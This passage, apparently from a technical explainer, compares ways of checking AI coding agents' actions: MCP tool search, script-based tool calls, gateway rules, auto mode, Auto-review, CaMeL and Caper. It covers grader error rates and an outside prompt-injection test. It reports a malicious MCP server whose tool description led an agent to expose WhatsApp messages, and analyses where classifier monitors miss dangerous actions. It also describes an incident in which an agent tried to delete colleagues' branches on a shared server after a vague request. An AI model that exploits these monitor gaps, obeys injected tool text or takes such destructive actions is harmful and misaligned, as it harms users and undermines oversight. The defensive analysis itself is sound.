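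In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search cuts the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, although the figures give 89%. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less because it already handled long lists better.

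OpenAI tested tool search on 250 tasks from Scale's MCP Atlas benchmark, with all of the benchmark's 36 servers connected. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI*, reports that token use fell by 47% with no loss of accuracy. The saving is probably smaller than Anthropic's because it is measured over whole tasks, including conversation and results that tool search doesn't shorten. Both companies were testing their own features.

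Search can also miss the right tool. It matches the model's query against names and descriptions, so Anthropic advises developers to choose a name like `search_slack_messages` over `query_slack`. Each search adds an exchange with the model, and loading every tool is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten.

Tool search became a common default during 2026. Huang dates its arrival in Claude Code to January, when it came on only if tool descriptions filled more than 10% of the context window. Codex CLI still loaded every definition in March but switched to tool search in June, as Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Search by Default*, describes. The other defaults below come from Anthropic's documentation, GitHub's documentation, Kiro's *Tool Search* and OpenAI's *Tool search*:

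| Product | Default for MCP tools |
|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | On, except with some older models, some cloud deployments and the HIPAA configuration |
| Codex CLI | On for servers that support it |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | On with supported models, once there are about 30 tools |
| Kiro IDE, a code editor | On since version 1.3 |
| OpenAI Agents API | On where the model and provider support it |
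| OpenAI Responses API | Off until the developer turns it on |

### Calling tools from a program

Tool search barely reduces the number of tokens that tool results use. An agent can reduce it by writing a program that calls several tools, processes their results and returns only the answer. Varda and Pai described this method for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in *Code Mode* in September 2025. Their software converts the tools of the connected MCP servers into functions in TypeScript, a programming language, and gives the model a single tool that runs code. They suggest that models write code better than they call tools directly because their training data include far more real code than tool calls.

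Their first version still loaded every function's description into the context, so it saved tokens on results but not on definitions. In its November post, Anthropic proposed putting each tool in its own file, so that the agent could open only the files it needed. In Anthropic's example, this reduces token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. Anthropic doesn't show how it calculated either number, so the example illustrates a possible saving but doesn't establish what a typical user would save.

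Anthropic's measured saving was smaller. On complex research tasks, average use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of internal knowledge retrieval and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark for AI assistants.

Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same short title, applies the method to Cloudflare's entire programming interface, which has more than 2,500 operations. Describing each one as an MCP tool would take 1.17 million tokens, or about 470 per operation. Cloudflare's server instead offers two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, which together take about 1,000 tokens. The agent writes one program to find the operations it needs and another to carry them out.

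In late 2026, calling tools from code was on by default less often than tool search was. According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, developers have to turn the feature on and mark each tool that programs may call. Anthropic also requires developers to mark the tools. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes a gateway that has the feature on by default, but an agent's client has to request it in the gateway's address.

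### One script, many actions

Suppose a manager asks an agent to email everyone in engineering who has exceeded the travel budget. The agent could write this script, adapted from one of Anthropic's examples:

```python
limits = get_budget_limits()

for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    expenses = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    total = sum(item["amount"] for item in expenses)
    if total > limits[person["level"]]:
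        send_email(person["email"],
                   "You have exceeded your travel budget.")
```

For a team of 20, the script makes 22 calls to read data and then sends up to 20 emails. The model reads only what the script prints, whereas with direct calls it would have to read every expense and add up the totals itself.

A grader that reads the script before it runs can compare the whole plan with the manager's request. But it can't determine how many emails the script will send or to whom, because that depends on data the script hasn't fetched yet. If the expense tool returned amounts in cents and the limits were in dollars, the script could email all 20 people even though its code looked reasonable.

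A gateway, by contrast, receives each email's actual recipient and text, so a policy engine can block outside addresses or, if its rules can count earlier calls, block any email after the fifth. But a single `send_email` call doesn't include the comparison of expenses with a limit that the script used to select the recipient, so the gateway can't check whether the selection was correct.

A check in the harness can consider a script's code and the calls it makes together if the harness tracks which script made each call. A grader could then judge an email's actual recipient alongside the code that selected it. Under OpenAI's design, the application receives the program's code, and each function call from the program carries the program's identifier. Anthropic labels such calls in a similar way. This link between call and script is in the two companies' own interfaces, not in the MCP call,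 so a gateway further along won't have it unless the harness passes it on.

The place where the script runs also determines who can check its calls:

| Where the script runs | What a check in the host receives | Where individual calls can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| In a sandbox that sends each call back to the harness | The script and each call | The harness, a gateway and the server |
| At a gateway, as in Cloudflare's portals | The script | The gateway and the servers behind it |
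| Inside the server, as with Cloudflare's own interface | The script | That server |

The last arrangement weakens rules based on tool names. Requests to list firewall settings and to delete them both arrive as a call to `execute`, with a program as the argument. An outside policy engine would have to interpret the program to tell them apart. Cloudflare therefore relies on the access token, which it limits to permissions the user selected when connecting the agent. The program can't exceed those permissions, but if they include changing the firewall, the token doesn't prevent wrong changes.

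### Stopping a program partway through

OpenAI advises developers to default to direct calls for anything that writes data or needs approval, so that it is clear what the user has authorized. In the travel example, the script would return a list of names, and the agent would then propose each email separately. The checking layer could review each email, and the script would still keep the expense data out of the agent's context.

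If a program makes such calls, OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of each one and to require approval for high-impact actions, whichever program made them. An approval rule on an MCP tool can pause the program until someone responds. The program has no direct network access or general-purpose file system, so it can affect other systems only through the tools the developer enabled.

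A denial is harder to handle in the middle of a program. When a checker blocks a call made by a script, the reason goes to the script and reaches the model only if the script passes it on. If the script was sending emails, some may already have gone out. Running it again could send the same people a second copy, which is why OpenAI recommends tools that are safe to call twice.

Scripts also offer some protection, because an injected instruction in an expense description can't redirect the model if the script adds up the amounts and discards the text. Anthropic describes a harness that replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model reads them, and restores the real values when a later call needs them. This resembles CaMeL's separation of untrusted data from the planning model. But an ordinary script doesn't tag each value with its source, so a policy can't depend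 on whether a recipient's address came from the staff directory or from an attacker.

Agents can also save a working script and reuse it. *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a weblog comment on Anthropic's post, suggests that a new tool written by an agent should be reviewed before anyone runs it. A reviewer could then spend more time on a script than on an ordinary approval prompt. The individual calls would still need checks, because the same script can do harm when run with different data.

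Somebody also has to run the sandbox, limit its resources and monitor it. Anthropic acknowledges that direct tool calls avoid this work and its security risks, so the saving in tokens may not be worth it for a small task.

### The case for command-line tools

An agent that can write code may not need MCP. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, wrote that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because he found command-line programs and software libraries more effective. Command-line programs usually describe their own options, so an agent can look up what a program does when it needs it, without filling its context with definitions beforehand. The shell can also pass one program's output straight to another, so intermediate results don't have to go through the model.

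Since Willison wrote that, tool search has weakened the argument about definitions, and calling MCP tools from code has weakened the argument about results. The remaining dispute is about how well models use each kind of tool and how well anyone can check what the models do.

A typed call, with a named tool and separate arguments, is easier to check than a line of shell text. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* documentation shows how a Codex user can enable only two tools on a server, `read` and `search`, and let `search` run without approval. According to documentation from March 2026, Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool marked as destructive, even if the server also marks the tool as read-only.

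Shell commands are harder to check, since their text often doesn't determine what they will do. Since June 2026, Codex has required approval for PowerShell commands with executable parts that its safety classifier can't inspect, according to Vaughan. This keeps those commands from running without approval, but it also adds prompts for commands that may be harmless.

MCP also makes credentials easier to contain. In Varda and Pai's design, the program that supervises the agent holds the access tokens and adds them to each request, so the agent's code can't leak them. A command-line program often uses a login stored on the user's machine, which other commands may be able to read. Carey adds that a shell exposes much more to attack than an isolated sandbox, though his company sells such sandboxes. A gateway can also log the tool, the arguments and its decision for every MCP call, while a record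 of shell commands may not show what they changed.

Broad tools such as `execute_sql` or Cloudflare's `execute` offer fewer of these advantages than more specific tools do. A company can also get much of the same protection by giving a command-line program a token with narrow permissions and running it in a sandbox.

Command-line tools probably add little checking work for a coding agent, because the agent needs a shell to build and test software anyway. Adding an MCP server doesn't make that shell safer. An office agent that sends messages and edits customer records may not need a shell. If it doesn't, typed calls are worth some extra context, because they let a company set limits without interpreting code.

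### Servers written by other people

Every server a user adds is also a program that somebody else wrote and can change. In the NSA's WhatsApp example, the malicious server changed only its own tool description, yet the agent exposed messages from the user's WhatsApp connection. One bad server could therefore reach data the user had entrusted to another.

Tool search may make this kind of attack easier to miss. A tool's definition can enter the context mid-task, long after the user connected the server. The search also favours tools whose descriptions match many requests, so an attacker could write descriptions that match as many as possible. OpenAI allows applications to supply tools that weren't in the original request, but tells developers to validate their definitions and expose only trusted ones.

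Companies have several partial defences:

- **Registries** help users find a server and identify its publisher, but a listing doesn't prove that the server is safe. As Yao and colleagues found, most destructive tools in the official MCP registry lack even a confirmation step on the server.
- **Version pinning** means installing one fixed version of a local server, so that its code changes only when someone chooses to update it. This blocks a harmful update, but not a server whose original code already contains a delayed change. It also holds back security fixes until someone installs them. A user can't pin a remote server, because its owner controls the code that runs.
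- **Review of tool descriptions** can catch a change like the one in the WhatsApp example, though not one that affects only the server's code. Vaughan describes a research system, ScaleMCP, that already computes a fingerprint of each tool's definition to detect changes. It uses the fingerprints to keep its search index current, but a host could use them to require a new approval.

Organizations can now also grant employees access to servers centrally through their login system, using a stable MCP extension, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. This moves the decision from each employee to an administrator, who may have more time to investigate the server. The administrator still has to decide which tools to allow and how much access each token needs, because a server that was safe during review may not stay safe.

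## One request through every design, and what the error rates imply

An administrator who sets an agent's permissions must decide whether it may delete things on a shared server. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and colleagues may still have needed the ones on the server.

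Suppose the agent selects three branches. The user has finished with `login-fix` and `old-banner`, but `payments-v2` holds a colleague's unfinished work. If the agent uses an MCP tool, its call to delete the colleague's branch might contain:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_branch",
  "arguments": { "repository": "shop", "branch": "payments-v2" }
}
```

If it uses the shell, one line can delete all three:

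```
git push origin --delete login-fix old-banner payments-v2
```

Anthropic has described how auto mode should treat this request. The outcomes below for the other four designs are inferred from how each one works, not from test results.

### A rule at the gateway

A Cedar rule could forbid `delete_branch` altogether or restrict its arguments. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness for coding agents, represents such a permission as a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect and φ is a test on the arguments. The permission covers a call if it has effect e and its arguments pass φ. Here e would be the deletion of a branch, and φ could require a name that begins with `temp/`. That rule would protect `payments-v2`, but it would also block the two deletions the user wanted. It couldn't test whether a branch is old unless the call included a date.

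The shell command goes straight to the code server, so the gateway never receives it. A company could write a rule for shell commands, but Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule matching the start of a push command misses the same push written differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests placing a typed service in front of the platform and treating deletion as a separate decision from other permissions. If the agent's own login to the code server doesn't allow deletion, both the MCP call and the shell command will fail there.

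### Auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Shell commands and calls to external tools both go to the classifier, so it should block the MCP call too. If the user then writes "delete login-fix and old-banner on the server", the classifier should allow a command that deletes only those two branches.

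The block isn't certain, though. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had accepted a vague request like this one as consent. Deleting old branches was one of the four tasks in the stress test by Ji and colleagues, and the early classifier let through 70.3% of the unauthorized changes it reviewed.

In Codex, the default sandbox blocks the network access that the shell command needs, so the agent has to ask Auto-review. The MCP call also goes to Auto-review if the tool's annotations or the user's settings require approval.

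Auto-review's verdict is harder to predict because the reviewer also reads tool results. If the list of branches shows that a colleague changed `payments-v2` yesterday, the reviewer will probably deny the request. If the list shows only names, or if all three branches look abandoned, the reviewer may approve a server-side deletion that the user never intended.

### CaMeL and Caper

CaMeL's privileged model would have to write its program before it knew which branches existed:

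```python
for branch in list_remote_branches("shop"):
    if branch.last_commit < months_ago(6):
        delete_branch("shop", branch.name)
```

The user never mentioned six months, but the interpreter would apply the limit that the model chose. Without a policy for `delete_branch`, the program would delete every branch older than six months. A policy that accepts only names the user typed would stop every deletion or ask the user about it, because the branch names are tagged as coming from the server.

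The tags also work for a shell command if the program inserts the branch names into the command's text. But if a single command both finds and deletes the branches, the privileged model has written the whole command, so a policy based on where the text came from would not block it.

Caper reviews only shell commands, so it would leave the MCP call to the harness. It would run the `git push` command in a container without network access, where the push would fail. The effects report would show an attempt to reach the code server but not the loss of three branches, because those branches are on another machine. The grader would therefore have to rely mainly on the command and the conversation.

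Even a wrong approval wouldn't delete anything in this setup, because Caper runs an approved command only once and that run has already failed. If a company let the container connect to the code server, the branches would disappear during the trial, and restoring the snapshot wouldn't bring them back. *Shall We Approve?* suggests sending the traffic to a recording proxy that returns placeholder answers, so the report includes the request but the server never receives it.

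Caper is better suited to branches on the user's own machine, because it can observe and reverse those deletions. Small differences in a command can matter, because Git's `-d` option refuses to delete a branch with unmerged work, while `-D` deletes it anyway. The SABER benchmark's original rules for one task treated the two options as the same, and Wu and colleagues had to correct those rules.

### The five designs compared

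| Checking layer | What it sees | Who writes its rules | Where it stands | What follows a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway rule (AgentCore Policy) | The caller's identity, the tool, its arguments and, for some rules, earlier calls | The company's administrators | Between the harness and the MCP servers | The tool doesn't run, and the gateway logs the decision |
| Auto mode | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls, project instructions and some facts about the environment | Anthropic, with additions by users and administrators | Before actions that aren't exempt from review | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer route; repeated denials bring back prompts in interactive sessions |
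| Auto-review | The exact request and a shortened transcript that includes tool results | OpenAI, with changes by companies or users | At the edge of the sandbox | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer route; repeated denials end its turn |
| CaMeL | The call, its arguments, and where each value came from and who may read it | The developer, for each sensitive tool | In the interpreter, before each tool call | The call doesn't run, or the system asks the user |
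| Caper | The task, the conversation, the command and its observed effects | Caper's developers, in the grader's prompt | After a trial run, before the changes become permanent | Caper restores the snapshot, and the agent gets a reason |

### Most blocks are mistaken when danger is rare

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose a grader with these error rates reviews 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The 10 is an assumption, because Anthropic hasn't published the real frequency. Rounded to whole actions, the results are:

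| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| Total | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

Only about one block in six is correct, although the grader allows 99.6% of harmless actions. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

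With these numbers, the share of blocks that are correct is 0.00083 / (0.00083 + 0.003996), or about 17%. For half of the blocks to be correct, about 48 of the 10,000 actions would have to be dangerous.

With only the first of auto mode's two stages, there would be 849 mistaken blocks instead of 40.

Forty mistaken blocks are tolerable only if the agent can recover from them quickly. If each block ended the session and the errors were independent, an agent making 500 harmless calls would have only a 13% chance of finishing (0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If each block instead required only one extra attempt, the same agent would lose perhaps a minute.

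Recovery should also involve the user as little as possible. A user who had to rule on all 48 blocks would find most of them mistaken and might start overriding them without reading, which is approval fatigue again. In the branch example, the agent can recover by listing the branches it wants to delete and asking one specific question. A mistaken block does little harm because the branches still exist, whereas a mistaken approval could lose a colleague weeks of work.

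### What a second grader adds

Adding another grader and letting either one block an action can catch some of the remaining dangerous actions. If the first grader misses 17% of dangerous actions, the second misses 10%, and their errors are independent, the pair would miss 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7%. If the first grader also misses every action the second misses, the pair would miss 10%, the same as the second grader alone.

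Most pairs of graders will fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors on dangerous actions. Then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

| Correlation between errors | Dangerous actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.21 | 4.1% |
| 0.56 | 8.0% |
| 0.74, the highest possible with these miss rates | 10% |

The second grader also adds false alarms. If its false-positive rate were 0.9% and the errors on harmless actions were independent, the combined rate would be about 1.3%. The two graders would then mistakenly block about 130 of the 9,990 harmless actions, instead of 40 with the first alone, but they would stop between 9 and 9.8 of the ten dangerous actions, instead of 8.3.

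### How often language models share errors

The correlations of 0.21 and 0.56 come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who tested language models as judges of which of two answers was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. They convert such a figure into an equivalent number of independent judges:

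n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each made only about 32 errors on the 400 pairs, so the correlation is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68).

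Other studies have also found that models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, and cites two 2025 papers that found them between models from different providers. One of these, by Goel and colleagues, also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

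Choosing a grader from another company may therefore help less than expected. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges on a scale where 0 means that two models err on the same claims no more often than chance and 1 means that they err on exactly the same claims. Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba scored 0.78, while the two Qwen models scored only 0.52 with each other.

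In Hossain and colleagues' tests, pairing a frontier model with a weaker open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the weaker judges were less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

These studies measured judgements of text, not approvals of actions, so the 8.0% in the table only illustrates the effect correlation can have. It doesn't estimate how any real pair of graders would perform.

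### A grader from the agent's own family

Auto mode normally uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier that judges actions proposed by a Claude agent. According to Anthropic, if that model is unavailable, Claude Code usually falls back to the model running the session, so the same model can propose an action and judge it. Since version 2.1.302, users have been able to choose another classifier model.

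Judging an action in a separate context removes one source of leniency. In one of Khullar and colleagues' experiments, models rated code patches that either passed or failed their tests. The ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with a score of 0.99 when the model judged the patch in a fresh context and 0.89 when it judged the patch in the same response in which it wrote it, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Auto mode's classifier runs in a separate call, so it should avoid most of this bias. It can still make the same mistaken assumptions as the agent, for example about what people usually mean by "clean up".

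How much this matters depends on the test. A grader reviewing a dangerous action sees a mistake the agent has already made, so the relevant number is how often the grader approves the kinds of mistakes this agent makes. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes close to measuring that, because Claude agents proposed the 52 actions and a Claude model judged them. The figure therefore already includes any effect of the agent and grader coming from the same model family. Auto-review's miss rate of about 10% may not include that effect, because it comes from synthetic cases.

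Isolating the effect would require testing, on the same real mistakes, equally accurate graders from the agent's model family and from another family. Neither company has reported such a test.

Human review isn't fully independent of a grader either. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked 13.6% of all dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they blocked only 6.

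Checks that use different evidence are more likely to fail on different cases. In the branch example, two graders that read the same conversation could both interpret "old branches" as including those on the server. A login without permission to delete branches would still stop the command, because the permission check doesn't depend on interpreting the user's request.

### The Trajectory Labs comparison

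Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injections, in the versions available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic reports that the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and that it never received the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as theft of private data or financial fraud. Both products used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs supplied through MCP.

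| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the grader | Attacks that succeeded with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, average | 0.09% | 0% (auto mode) |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of successful attacks fell from about 137 of 720 without the reviewer to 42 with it, a reduction of 69%. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, because the runs without the reviewer used Full Access, which also turns off the sandbox.

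The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. If each of the three faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% corresponds to about two successful attacks in 2,160. Auto mode could improve on that only by stopping those two, so the test provides almost no evidence of how good its classifier is. Without graders, the agents differed by 18.94 percentage points, more than the 13.2 points that Auto-review and the sandbox removed together.

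The results therefore don't show that auto mode is a better grader than Auto-review. A fair comparison would have both grade the same agent's actions, preferably an agent that attacks often redirect, so that each grader had plenty of dangerous actions to judge.

Other details limit the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. The testers left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Those protections might have changed the results, especially since OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. The attacks were tuned to work on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the results. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

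The finding of zero successful attacks is less certain than 720 attempts per model might suggest, because the attempts were ten runs each of only 72 scenarios. If we treat the scenarios as the sample, zero successes is still consistent with attacks working in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The attacks also weren't designed to defeat auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time.

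### Time, tokens and upkeep

Wu and colleagues measured the running costs of several checks on the same set of SABER tasks:

| Check | Median time per decision | Model cost of the check per task |
|---|---|---|
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | Under 0.01 seconds | Under $0.0001 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guardrail model | 0.64 seconds | $0.0016 |
| Caper | 3.2 seconds, plus 0.5 to 1.5 for the sandbox | $0.0135 |
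| Auto mode with an OpenAI model as classifier | Not reported | At most $0.055 |

Caper's grader cost about 2.5 times as much as the agent it checked, which cost $0.0053 per task. The agent ran on an inexpensive model, so the ratio would be lower if the agent ran on a more expensive one. The figure for auto mode is an upper limit because it ignores caching.

The slowest 5% of Caper's decisions took more than 6.4 seconds, compared with 11.4 seconds for the same grader without the effects report.

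Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors the delay Auto-review adds, but they publish no figures for time or tokens. The sandbox probably keeps both low, since only 720 of 10,000 actions in their snapshot needed review. If each review took 3.2 seconds, as in Caper, reviewing those 720 would take 38 minutes, and reviewing all 10,000 would take almost nine hours.

Gateway rules and CaMeL's policies use no model tokens, but CaMeL's separate models and programs used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling on the median AgentDojo task.

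Many auto mode users no longer pay for the classifier's tokens, although they still wait for its decisions. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a reference page on a personal website, says that charges ended for API, Enterprise and cloud customers in September 2026, when the classifier began running on the server by default. If a company's own relay or its cloud provider doesn't support running it there, Claude Code sends separate classifier requests, which some accounts still pay for.

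Somebody also has to write a new rule for a gateway or CaMeL whenever the company adds a sensitive tool or changes its arguments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing both what each limit blocks and what it allows. For branches, an administrator would confirm that the agent's ordinary login can't delete one, and that the clean-up login can delete the intended branch but can't take related destructive actions.

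Auto mode needs fewer exact rules because its classifier reads descriptions in plain language. Anthropic advises companies to list their code repositories and main internal services first, since this resolves the most common false blocks. Claude Code can draft the list from a project's files and recent commands.

These descriptions can go wrong too. If a company writes its own list of soft blocks and leaves out the marker that keeps the built-in ones, its list replaces all of them, including the rules against force pushes and production deployments.
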